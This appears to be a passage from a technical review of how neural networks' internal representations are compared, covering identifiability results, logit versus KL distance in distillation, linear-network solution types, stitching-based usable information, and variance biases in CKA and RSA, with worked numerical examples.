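The proof is short. The sum in the denominator is the same for every label, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

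log [*p*(*y*) / *p*(*k*)] = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*k*))

If a second network, with *f*′ and *g*′, gives the same probabilities, it must give the same ratios:

*f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*k*)) = *f*′(*x*)·(*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*k*))

Each pair of labels gives one such equation. With *M* independent equations, we can solve for the *M* activations in *f*(*x*), and the solution has the form *f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*). The matrix *A* depends only on the readout weights, so it is the same for every input.

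For example, suppose two networks have two activations each and three labels: cat, dog and truck. The first network's readout weights for these labels are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its first activation is then the log of *p*(dog)/*p*(cat), and its second is the log of *p*(truck)/*p*(cat). If a picture gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the first network's activations must be (ln 2, ln 7), or about (0.69, 1.95). Suppose the second network gives the same probabilities but has readout weights of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Its activations for that picture must be about (0.35, 1.60). For any picture, we can convert the first network's activations into the second's by halving the first activation and subtracting that half from the second.

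With only two labels, cat and dog, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and the second activation could be anything. Roeder and colleagues therefore add a diversity condition, which requires each network to have *M* linearly independent differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*k*). This takes at least *M* + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 activations in its last layer, so it needs at least 769 labels, and it has about 50,000, one for each token.

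Many image classifiers fail the condition. The digit classifier described at the start has 128 activations in its last hidden layer but only ten labels, which give at most nine independent equations. The activations can therefore vary along at least 119 dimensions without changing the output. If two such networks give identical outputs, that does not guarantee that a linear map relates their last hidden layers.

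The theorem also bears on the dispute about which changes a geometric measure should ignore. When its conditions hold, identical outputs guarantee a CCA score of 1, because CCA ignores every invertible linear map. The CKA score may still be below 1 and the Procrustes distance above zero, because *A* may stretch some directions more than others. This favours CCA if we want a measure that ignores whatever the outputs leave undetermined. The theorem does not answer the objection of Kornblith and colleagues that such stretches affect training.

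### How close trained networks come

Two separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how closely the result holds in practice. They began with an artificial task designed to meet all of the result's conditions. It had 18 classes, and the networks' last representation had two activations. After about 4,000 training steps, the mean CCA between two networks with different starting weights had risen to almost 1.

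Roeder and colleagues then trained networks to match a patch from the top half of a CIFAR-10 photograph with one from the bottom half of the same photograph, among distractors from other photographs. Linear similarity between separately trained networks rose during training, and was higher with more training data and with wider hidden layers, from 64 to 8,192 units. The representations they compared always had 64 activations, so the inflated similarity scores that wide layers can produce, which we saw earlier, cannot explain the effect of width.

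A final experiment used SVCCA to compare the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but does not show that the theorem explains the result.

### Nearly identical outputs guarantee much less

Two networks can have almost the same outputs, as measured by KL divergence (the usual measure of distance between probability distributions), without having almost linearly related representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that, however small a KL divergence we choose, some pair of networks is at least that close but has last representations that no linear map relates.

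Their proof constructs such pairs by rearranging clusters. Suppose a network has two activations and four labels, and its readout weight vectors for cat, dog, truck and ship all have length ρ and point in the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Every picture's activation vector has length 1 and points roughly in the direction of the correct label's weights, so the pictures form four clusters around a circle.

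A second network swaps the readout weights for dog and truck and moves their clusters to match, so every picture is still close to the direction of its own label. Cats and trucks are on opposite sides of the circle in the first network but at right angles in the second. Linear maps keep opposite points opposite, so no linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second.

A picture of a cat whose activations point 10° away from the cat direction, towards 90°, has the same activations in both networks. If ρ is 3, both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.89. The first gives "dog" 0.078 and "truck" 0.002, while the second gives "dog" 0.002 and "truck" 0.078. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.26.

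Increasing ρ to 18 leaves the activations unchanged, and both networks then give "cat" a probability above 0.999999. In the first network "dog" is now about a billion times more probable than "truck", and in the second the reverse is true. But KL divergence weights each label by its probability, and both labels are so improbable that the divergence has fallen to about 0.00001.

Nielsen and colleagues built a pair of this kind and measured it at six values of ρ.

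| Length of readout weights (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs become almost indistinguishable while the mean CCA stays near 0.001. This is consistent with the theorem about identical outputs, because the divergence reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely large weights.

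The same construction applies to training loss. If every training input has a single correct label, both networks can have a loss arbitrarily close to zero while their representations remain far from linearly related. A very low loss therefore does not show that two networks have similar representations, even in the last layer.

### Rearranged clusters in trained networks

To look for the same effect in networks that were not constructed to show it, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, each with only two activations in its last representation. In all ten, the automobile cluster was next to the truck cluster, and cat was next to dog. Other neighbours varied. Airplane and bird were adjacent in five networks, while in four others the frog cluster lay between them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so similar that placing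 their clusters apart would increase the loss, while other clusters can go in several equally good places.

In one pair of these networks, trucks were between automobiles and ships in the first and between automobiles and horses in the second. The mean CCA was 0.55, although the two networks had almost the same loss on test pictures, 1.19 and 1.18.

This is good evidence that equal performance does not require the same geometry, but it is not an instance of the theorem. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. If we draw a label at random from one network's probabilities, the other network typically gives that label only about a third as much probability. Neither network was close to zero loss either, since a loss of 1.18 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.31 for the correct label.

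The two-activation layer also makes rearrangement unusually likely. Each cluster on a circle has only two neighbours, so which classes end up side by side can vary between networks. In nine or more dimensions, all ten clusters could be the same distance apart. The effect may therefore be weaker in ordinary classifiers, whose last layers are much wider.

Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between outputs that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. It depends on how much the difference between two networks' log-probabilities varies across inputs and across labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the networks' representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε, where M is the number of activations. With two activations, the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about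 1.55.

Even so, smaller distances went with more similar representations in a simpler task. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points on a plane, with hidden layers 16 to 256 units wide, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. As the layers got wider, separately trained networks had closer outputs by this distance and more similar representations. The last representation again had the same size throughout, so this agrees with Roeder and colleagues' earlier finding that larger networks come closer to the linear relation.

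### Closeness in logits is enough

In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this distance with a simpler one. They shift each network's logits so that they add up to zero for every input, which does not change the probabilities. If *u*(*x*) and *u*′(*x*) are the shifted logits, the logit distance *d* is given by

*d*² = average of ‖*u*(*x*) − *u*′(*x*)‖²

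The logit distance counts a disagreement about two improbable labels as much as one about the most probable labels. For the cat picture, the squared differences add up to about 24 when ρ is 3 and about 870 when ρ is 18. The logit distance therefore grows as the KL divergence shrinks, and correctly shows that the two networks are not alike.

When the logit distance is small, the last representations must be close to linearly related:

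mean CCA ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*M*μ)

Here μ is the variance of one network's logits along their *M*th principal component. The logits come from *M* activations, so they vary in at most *M* directions, and μ is the variance in the direction where they vary least. If *M* is 10, μ is 0.5 and *d*² is 1, the mean CCA must be at least 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. If μ is only 0.05, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. CCA weights all directions equally, so a small error in the logits can greatly reduce the correlation in a direction where they hardly vary.

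Closeness in logits also guarantees closeness in KL divergence, which can be at most *d*²/2. The reverse holds only if no label's probability gets too small. If both networks always give every label a probability of at least τ, and τ is below 1/3, then

*d*² ≤ (4(ln τ)² / τ) × KL

For a minimum probability of 0.001, ln τ is −6.91 and its square is 47.7, so the factor is 4 × 47.7 / 0.001, or about 190,000. Guaranteeing that *d*² is at most 1, as in the example above, would require a KL divergence below about 0.000005. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, the least probable token can't have a probability above 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. A better proof could not improve the bound much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that its dependence on τ is the best possible apart from the logarithm.

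They conclude that if a small KL divergence does guarantee some kind of geometric similarity, it is probably not a linear kind. They cite Huh and colleagues' finding that similarity between large models is clearer when measured by nearest neighbours than by standard linear measures. The rearranged clusters show how this can happen, because when a whole cluster moves, most pictures in it keep the same nearest neighbours. Neighbour overlap could therefore stay high even as CCA falls almost to zero.

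### What a student network inherits

These results are useful in distillation, where engineers train a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence between them. Nielsen and colleagues compared the KL divergence with two other objectives, the absolute and the squared differences between the networks' logits. They used an artificial task with seven classes, CIFAR-100 photographs in 100 classes, and synthetic pictures of birds in 33 classes. For each task they trained five teachers and five students per teacher.

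| Task | Student trained on | Label accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Artificial | Absolute logit differences | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Artificial | Squared logit differences | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | 49.3% | 0.76 |
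| Birds | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| Birds | Absolute logit differences | 92% | 0.99 |
| Birds | Squared logit differences | 92% | 0.99 |

Within each task, the three kinds of student were about equally accurate, but those trained on logits had representations much more like their teacher's.

Students trained on the bird pictures can also lose information about the pictures' attributes. Each picture has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour, and Nielsen and colleagues had trained the teachers to represent these as well as the classes. A linear classifier could identify the attribute from a teacher's last representation 92% of the time. For students trained on KL divergence, this fell to 6%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. It was 75% for students trained on absolute logit differences and 72% for those trained on squared differences. Increasing the KL-trained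 students' activations from two towards the teacher's ten soon raised their label accuracy to the teacher's, but did not restore the attribute information.

The theory offers an explanation. If a linear formula can read an attribute from the teacher's activations, the logit distance between teacher and student limits how much worse the best such formula can do on the student's activations. Some of the information about crest colour may be present only in how the teacher ranks very improbable classes, which barely affects KL divergence.

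However, the experiments don't isolate the choice of measure as cleanly as the theorem does. On the artificial task and the birds, the students trained on logits were closer to their teachers even in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. The KL-trained students had therefore not minimised KL divergence as far as possible, and part of their disadvantage may come from less successful training. This is another reason to train on logits, but it makes the KL-trained students a poor example of networks that match closely in KL divergence and still differ in geometry.

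Matching logits can also do harm. If a teacher's ranking of improbable labels is mostly noise, the student will learn that noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models, where labels greatly outnumber activations and the theory should fit best.

In Yang and Park's experiment, copying a good model's outputs did not help the poor models. Small differences between improbable outputs may also have mattered there, though nobody has checked this.

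### Four kinds of solution in a linear network

None of these theorems covers earlier layers, and in 2025 Nielsen and colleagues described identifiability for those layers as an open problem. The clearest results so far come from Braun and colleagues' analysis of two-layer linear networks, which compute *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The readout of such a network can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations.

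If the hidden layer is wide enough, it can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels it. An invertible linear map then no longer relates every pair of solutions, because a representation with only the relevant information can't linearly predict one that also contains irrelevant information.

Braun and colleagues worked out every setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible training error, and distinguished four types of solution by what else they minimise. For each type, they asked whether the task determines the dot products between the network's representations of different inputs, which are used to compute CKA and some versions of RSA.

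| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Is the table fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The squared entries of the overall map, *W*₂*W*₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | The squared hidden activations plus the squared readout weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | The squared weights of both layers | Yes |

The four-input example shows why small weights determine the table. Suppose a network has to output the two numbers it receives, and its inputs are the four points of *H*. One solution passes the numbers through the hidden layer unchanged, so its representation is *H*. Another multiplies the first number by 10 and divides it by 10 on the way out, so its representation is *S*. The squared weights add up to 4 in the first network and about 102 in the second.

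More generally, if the first layer stretches a direction by a factor *q* and the readout undoes this, that direction contributes *q*² + 1/*q*² to the total. This contribution is smallest when *q* is 1. The minimum-weight solutions therefore stretch no direction, so they can differ from *H* only by rotations and reflections. These do not change dot products, so all of these solutions have the same table as *H*.

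Braun and colleagues illustrated the difference with 16 items, such as a pea, arranged in a tree of categories. The inputs were random numbers, and the network had to output each item's categories (alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on). With the minimum representation norm, items that were closer in the tree had more similar activations. With the minimum weight norm, the table reflected both the tree and accidental similarities between the random inputs. They also found a general solution whose hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant and whose table did not reflect the tree.

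The two minimum-norm types generally have different tables, so two networks can compute the same function, each have a fixed table, and still get an RSA score below 1. Braun and colleagues also moved networks at random among solutions of one type. The RSA score between networks with fixed tables stayed constant, but it fluctuated unpredictably when either network was a least-squares solution, even if both computed the same function.

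### Why some kinds of robustness fix the geometry

Since so many arrangements work equally well, Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages that might explain why a network, or a brain, would end up with one that reflects the task: generalisation to new data, robustness to noise in the inputs and robustness to noise in the weights. Only robustness to noise in the weights determines the table.

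Noise in the weights affects equivalent solutions differently. Large hidden activations amplify errors in the readout weights, and large readout weights amplify errors in the first layer. If we add independent noise with a small variance σ² to every weight in the example with *H* and *S*, the average squared error in the output is about 8σ² for the network with representation *H* and 204σ² for the one with representation *S*. The most robust solution has to keep both the activations and the readout weights small. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise in each layer, the most robust solutions are exactly those with the minimum representation norm.

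Input noise passes through both layers, so its effect on the output depends only on their product, *W*₂*W*₁. The networks with representations *H* and *S* have the same product, so they are equally robust to input noise. Choosing the network most robust to this noise leads to a least-squares solution, which leaves the hidden geometry almost entirely unconstrained.

Good generalisation doesn't force a particular geometry either. A network's error on new inputs depends on its overall function, and there are many ways to divide even the function that generalises best between the two layers. But if the network is trained further, the arrangement of its hidden layer can affect what it learns next, as it did in Yang and Park's models.

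### The same freedom in a ReLU network

Nobody has completely described the solutions for nonlinear networks, but the ReLU network whose activations Braun and colleagues reshaped into two elephants shows that nonlinear networks have a similar freedom. Before the reshaping, it was an ordinary digit classifier trained from small random weights, and its table of similarities clearly reflected the ten digits.

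The reshaping kept only the predicted labels of the training pictures fixed, which is a weaker requirement than identical behaviour. The probabilities behind the labels could change, and so could the labels of other pictures. Braun and colleagues therefore also made changes that provably preserve the network's outputs on the data:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
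- adding units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- changing the weights on input directions that never occur in the data, such as a pixel that is blank in every picture.

With changes of this kind they could again produce a table that did not reflect the digits, this time without altering the outputs.

They then tested each change on eight trained networks, and the results were much like those for linear networks. When they added noise to the weights, the first three changes made accuracy fall faster than in the original networks. For example, the added units have no effect while their outgoing weights are exactly zero, but noise in those weights lets their random activations reach the output. Duplicated units did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. Changing the weights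 on unused input directions made no difference when the noise was in the weights, but it made the networks sensitive to noise in the inputs. With almost no noise of either kind, none of the changes increased the test error.

Ordinary training may favour the more robust arrangements. Many training methods penalise large weights, and starting from small weights also tends to produce small-norm solutions. Braun and colleagues suggest that this could explain why separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, often have similar representations even though their behaviour does not require it. They call this an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of the learning process, rather than a general principle. Two networks with the same outputs could therefore differ in geometry if only one was trained with a penalty on large weights.

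## Does the same geometry guarantee the same behaviour?

Networks with identical outputs can have very different geometry in their hidden layers. Identical geometry seems more likely to guarantee identical behaviour, because a readout uses only the activations. If two layers encode every input in the same way, a readout that works on one should work on the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves a version of this, but its theorem requires a perfect match. A representation with a similarity score of 0.99 can still fail completely at a task.

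### Information that a readout can use

The proof builds on usable information, a concept that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced to take account of limited computing power. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else the encrypted message is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

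usable information = (lowest loss without the representation) − (lowest loss with it)

The loss is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a predictor gives to the correct answer. "Lowest" means the lowest that any predictor in the family can reach.

In the four-input example, two inputs have the label + and two have −. Without the activations, the best predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. With the original representation *H*, a linear classifier can use the sign of the second unit to bring the loss as close to 0 as we like, so *H* has 1 bit of linearly usable information about the label. If + instead means that the two units have the same sign, no linear classifier can bring the loss below 1 bit. The linearly usable information is then 0, although a small network could still compute the label. If a further layer multiplied the two units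 together, a linear classifier could read the label from the result, so computation can create usable information, although it cannot create information in the ordinary sense.

### Why one stitch is not enough

Almudévar and Ortega apply this idea to stitching. Their family contains the receiver's readout on its own and the same readout after any allowed stitch. They show that the receiver's representation then has this much usable information beyond what the sender's provides:

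(lowest stitched loss) − (receiver's own loss)

or 0 if the difference is negative. Suppose the receiver has the stretched representation *S*, and the sender has *D*, which lacks the unit that carries the label. The receiver's own loss is close to 0 and the best stitched loss is 1 bit, so the gap is the whole label. In the other direction the gap is 0, because *S* contains everything in *D*.

This asymmetry is common within a single network. A layer turns its input into its output, so it is a perfect stitch in the forward direction. If the layer discards information, no stitch in the other direction can recover it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore train a stitch each way and keep the lower of the two relative accuracies.

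Perfect stitching in both directions does not show that two representations contain the same information about the task, although they also claim that it does. Suppose two networks' representations each consist only of a guess at a yes-or-no label. Each guess is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. If we pass either guess straight to the other network's readout, the loss stays the same, so both gaps are 0. Yet the guesses differ on 18% of inputs, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time, so each adds information that the other lacks. Two-way stitching can show that two representations are equally useful on average, but not that they are useful for the same inputs.

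### What exact reconstruction guarantees

The main theorem avoids this problem because it compares activations input by input. If an allowed map turns the first representation into exactly the second, we can use that map as the stitch. The second network's readout then receives the activations it would normally get, so its output is unchanged on every input. If another allowed map works in the opposite direction, the first network's readout can use the second representation too.

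This argument holds whatever the readouts do. The two representations support any given task equally well, as long as the input determines the correct answer and the family allows us to apply a map followed by a readout. *H* and *S* meet these conditions if the family includes all linear maps, since we can multiply the first unit by 10 to get from *H* to *S* and divide it by 10 to get back.

A perfect score on a geometric measure guarantees the same behaviour only if it means that each representation can be reconstructed from the other. A linear CKA of 1 meets this condition because the two representations then differ only by a rotation or reflection, uniform scaling and a shift. A CCA score of 1 does not, since *S* and *D* receive that score even though *S* cannot be reconstructed from *D*. Any guarantee covers only the inputs we tested.

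For imperfect matches, Almudévar and Ortega use a graded score:

score = 1 − (mean squared error of the best allowed map) / (total variance of the target)

They calculate this in both directions and again keep the lower value. The result depends on which maps they allow. For *H* and *S*, it is 1 when they allow any linear map, but 0.60 when they allow only rotations and uniform scaling.

### A test on 58 image classifiers

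Almudévar and Ortega trained or downloaded 58 image classifiers of 14 designs, covering six datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. They compared layers only between networks trained on the same dataset, and never joined a convolutional network to a fully connected one. This gave 314 pairs of networks and 12,459 comparisons between layers.

They first checked whether standard measures follow their geometric score when it allows rotations and uniform scaling. CKA accounted for 93.7% of the variance in the score, RSA for 91.2% and SVCCA for 65.0%. This analysis covered only the fully connected networks, which supplied 2,205 of the comparisons. It also compared geometric measures only with each other, so the high figure for CKA is not evidence that CKA predicts behaviour.

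To test that, they counted two layers as behaviourally similar if the relative accuracy after stitching was above 0.95. As the geometric score approached 1, so did the share of behaviourally similar pairs, as the theorem predicts. But many pairs with low geometric scores were behaviourally similar too. Almudévar and Ortega explain that a classifier needs only the information relevant to its labels, while the geometric score counts everything the layer represents. Part of the effect may come from the stitches, which they trained on the task. Smith and colleagues obtained high accuracy from such stitches even when the sender was random noise.

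A further test used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. With the same frozen networks, behavioural similarity was almost always at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes. Two networks that differ in how well they separate oaks from maples may recognise trees equally well.

The results are encouraging for ordinary image classifiers, but the sample was limited. The totals imply that the study used one network per design and dataset, so it did not compare copies of a design trained from different seeds. They also imply that it paired each network with itself, which adds some perfect matches. The study included no Transformers or language models.

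### A score of 0.99 with accuracy at chance

The four-input example shows what can go wrong when the score is just below perfect. We can reconstruct *D* exactly from *S*. The best map from *D* to *S* recovers the first unit of *S*, which has a variance of 100, but misses the second, which has a variance of 1. The lower of the two scores is therefore 100/101, or about 0.99. If we delete the first unit of *S* instead, the lower score is 1/101, or about 0.01.

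| What remains of *S* | Geometric score against *S* | Labels a readout can get right |
|---|---|---|
| Both units | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| First unit only (*D*) | 0.99 | 2 of 4 |
| Second unit only | 0.01 | 4 of 4 |

The theorem provides no threshold below 1 that guarantees the same behaviour. If we stretched the first unit by 100 instead of 10, deleting the second would leave the score at 0.9999, but the readout would still perform at chance.

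A guarantee for imperfect matches has to take the readout into account. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove one for linear stitches and squared-error loss:

extra loss from stitching ≤ κ²*A* + 2κ√(*AL*)

*A* is the mean squared distance between the best stitched activations and the receiver's own, and *L* is the receiver's own loss. The readout's steepness, κ, is the most its output can change per unit of change in the activations.

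Suppose the receiver has representation *S* and its readout returns the second unit, which is 1 for + and −1 for −. Then κ is 1 and *L* is 0. With *D* as the sender, *A* is 1, so the extra loss can be at most 1. It is exactly 1, because the stitched network can do no better than answer 0 every time. If we shrink *S* until its total variance is 1, *A* falls to 1/101, but the readout has to multiply the second unit by √101 to give the same answers. This raises κ² to 101, so the bound is still 1.

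A normalised score such as 0.99 measures *A* relative to the total variance but does not include κ, so two pairs of layers can have the same score while one receiver's readout is far more sensitive to the remaining mismatch. κ is also hard to calculate for a deep readout. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) derives a related bound for interpretability. Under certain assumptions, the error in linearly predicting each representation from the other limits how far the two networks' mechanistic interpretations can differ.

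### The same representation in networks that behave differently

Braun and colleagues conclude that the same representation can support different functions. This need not contradict the theorem, because two networks with identical geometry can give different answers if their readouts use different units.

The theorem still holds. If we feed the first network's activations into the second network's readout, we get exactly the second network's answers. Almudévar and Ortega's result concerns what a representation can support with a suitable readout, while Braun and colleagues describe what the whole network computes, including its readout. So even when two networks have perfectly similar geometry at one layer, we can't tell whether they behave alike unless we also know how their readouts compare.

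The suitable readout may also change over time. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the activations of linear networks, then moved the networks at random among solutions with the same output. The decoder soon failed, but each network's output stayed the same because its own readout changed along with the representation. They suggest this could explain representational drift in animals, where the neural activity for a stimulus changes over time while perception and behaviour remain stable.

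*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds a similar separation between geometry and behaviour in nonlinear networks. Changing a network's weights without changing its outputs can raise or lower its RSA score against a fixed reference, such as brain recordings. Networks that compute entirely different functions can approach the same highest and lowest scores. The range is as wide as possible when there are few test inputs relative to the number of values in each input, as is often the case with images. A high RSA score against brain recordings may therefore be weak evidence of what a network computes.

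### An average over many possible tasks

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams) offers a way to interpret imperfect similarity scores. Suppose we assign a target number to each input and train a linear readout on each of two representations to predict these targets, with a penalty on large weights. We then multiply the two readouts' predictions for each input and add up the results. The total is large if both readouts make strong predictions that agree.

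In their version of this procedure, the predictions from the two representations are proportional to *Kz* and *Lz*, where *z* is the list of targets and *K* and *L* are now the tables of dot products between inputs. The agreement is proportional to *z*ᵀ*KLz*. If the targets are independent random numbers with the same variance, the average agreement over all such tasks is proportional to

Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) *L*(*i*, *j*)

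which is the numerator of CKA. Normalising it gives CKA itself. If we penalise large predictions instead of large weights, the same procedure gives the average squared correlation from CCA.

Average agreement can be high even when a readout fails completely on one task. For *S* and *D*, all of the average agreement comes from targets that follow the first unit. When the target is the label, the readout on *S* gets every sign right, while the readout on *D* predicts 0 for every input. This failure barely lowers CKA because the label's unit has little influence on the score.

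The tasks are also unlike most real ones. Their targets are independent, so two nearly identical photographs of a cat are as likely to need different answers as photographs of a cat and a lorry. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead choose a fixed set of targets that matter for the comparison.

They also define a worst-case score, which is the agreement on the task where agreement is lowest. In its basic form this isn't much use, because any centred representation gives a prediction of 0 for a target that is the same for every input. The score therefore can't exceed 0, even for two identical representations. Procrustes distance is stricter than the average agreement. If it is small after suitable normalisation, the average difference between the readouts' predictions must also be small. The reverse holds only under extra conditions. But Procrustes distance can also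 be small when one important task fails, as it is for *S* and *D*.

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, aimed for a guarantee that covers every task. They intended their distance to be the largest typical difference between the predictions of two linear readouts, over all regression tasks with targets of limited size. The formula they compute is an upper bound on this difference, so a small value rules out a large difference on any of these tasks.

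The guarantee depends on λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights. For *S* and *D*, the GULP distance is close to 1 when λ is almost 0, about 0.50 when λ is 0.01, and about 0.01 when λ is 1. When λ is 1, the readout on *S* predicts about 0.01 for + and −0.01 for −, while the readout on *D* predicts 0 for both. These predictions are close, so the guarantee holds. But if we classify inputs by the sign of the prediction, the readout on *S* is always right, while the readout on *D* can't tell + from −. This may help explain why, in preliminary experiments by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, GULP failed to predict performance on classification tasks even though it worked well for regression.

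### High scores without the task variable

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos and colleagues tested whether such failures can occur with real neural recordings. For each of five experiments with monkeys, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise its similarity to the recordings. During this process, they tested how well a linear classifier could read a task variable, such as the direction of a reach or the category of an object, from the artificial data.

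In one experiment, the monkeys saw coloured moving dots and had to attend to either their colour or their motion. A classifier could identify from the recordings which of the two mattered on a given trial. The artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 with these recordings, but the classifier never became as accurate on the artificial data. Scores based on ordinary linear regression had the same problem. Testing the regression on held-out conditions and penalising large weights did not always solve it.

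The score at which the artificial data contained most of the task information varied between measures and between experiments. In another experiment with moving dots, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. A score based on Procrustes distance had to exceed about 0.5 for one set of recordings and 0.8 for another.

Cloos and colleagues traced much of this to the order in which the optimised data captured the recordings' principal components. CKA depends mainly on the largest components, so the data could score highly before capturing the small ones, even if those carried the task variable. Data optimised for Procrustes distance captured the small components much earlier. When they optimised two measures together for one set of recordings, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA could come with a much lower Procrustes score.

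Ordinary training may seldom produce cases as extreme as noise that researchers have adjusted to score well. The path from noise to a high score also depends partly on the optimisation method. But Ding and colleagues' experiment with BERT showed that trained networks can keep useful information in low-variance directions, so the risk extends beyond artificial data. Cloos and colleagues recommend using their procedure to interpret scores for a particular measure and dataset. This gives a more meaningful reference point than a universal cut-off, but only for the task variables that researchers think to test.

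## Why geometric similarity is hard to interpret

Cloos and colleagues deliberately adjusted artificial data to get high similarity scores without encoding the task variable. Ordinary training can cause a milder version of this problem, because most of the variance in a layer may come from one thing the network computes and very little from another that it computes just as well. Similarity scores are also hard to check, since researchers seldom know how alike two networks are. When measures disagree, researchers have no agreed way to choose between them.

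### High variance does not mean high importance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry. The hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which requires knowing all four. The other 27 entries were irrelevant. After training, the networks output both facts perfectly for lists that were not in the training data.

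The two facts have the same role in the last hidden layer, since the readout computes each answer as a weighted sum of the same activations. Lampinen and colleagues calculated how much of the layer's variance they could predict from each fact alone. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 50% for the easy fact and about 5% for the hard one.

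Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network used these parts of its activations. For each fact, they took the difference between the activations expected when it was true and when it was false, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference from the network's activations. This could reverse the network's answer about either fact for every list without affecting its answer about the other. Reversing the answer about the hard fact took a much smaller change. The hard fact therefore mattered just as much to the output, despite having about a tenth of the variance.

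Part of the gap comes from the order in which the networks learned the two facts. They learned the easy fact almost at once, but its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard fact in many ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "X or Y, but not both", or for "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods need different intermediate results, so the relevant variance can be spread over several directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard fact first and counted all the variance related to the four entries in its truth table.

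Other influences have even less to do with what a network computes. Facts that were true in only 10% of the training examples had less variance than equally simple facts that were true in half of them. In Transformers, answers that came earlier in the output tended to have more variance. The easiest feature did not always have the most variance. When networks named an object's colour, texture and shape, colour had the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape had the most in ResNets, although shape was the hardest to learn for both. A fixed correction for difficulty would therefore not work.

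The effect on similarity scores can be large. CKA, for example, weights directions by their variance. Suppose a layer's activations depend only on the two facts, with a variance of 50 for the easy fact and 5 for the hard one. This layer shares exactly one fact with a layer that represents only the easy fact, and exactly one with a layer that represents only the hard fact. But its CKA with the first is 50/√(50² + 5²), or 0.995, while its CKA with the second is 5/√(50² + 5²), or 0.10.

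Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA in trained networks. Networks trained on both facts looked very similar to those trained on only the easy one, and very different from those trained on only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard facts looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy facts about the same inputs, even though the networks trained on easy facts could not do the hard tasks. RSA based on cosine distance gave similar results.

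This is a problem in neuroscience, where researchers often compare how well a model predicts one person's brain activity with how well another person's brain activity predicts it. They call the second figure the noise ceiling and treat it as the best score a model could get. But if two brains compute the same hard feature in different ways, the noise ceiling doesn't reflect that feature, and a model can reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

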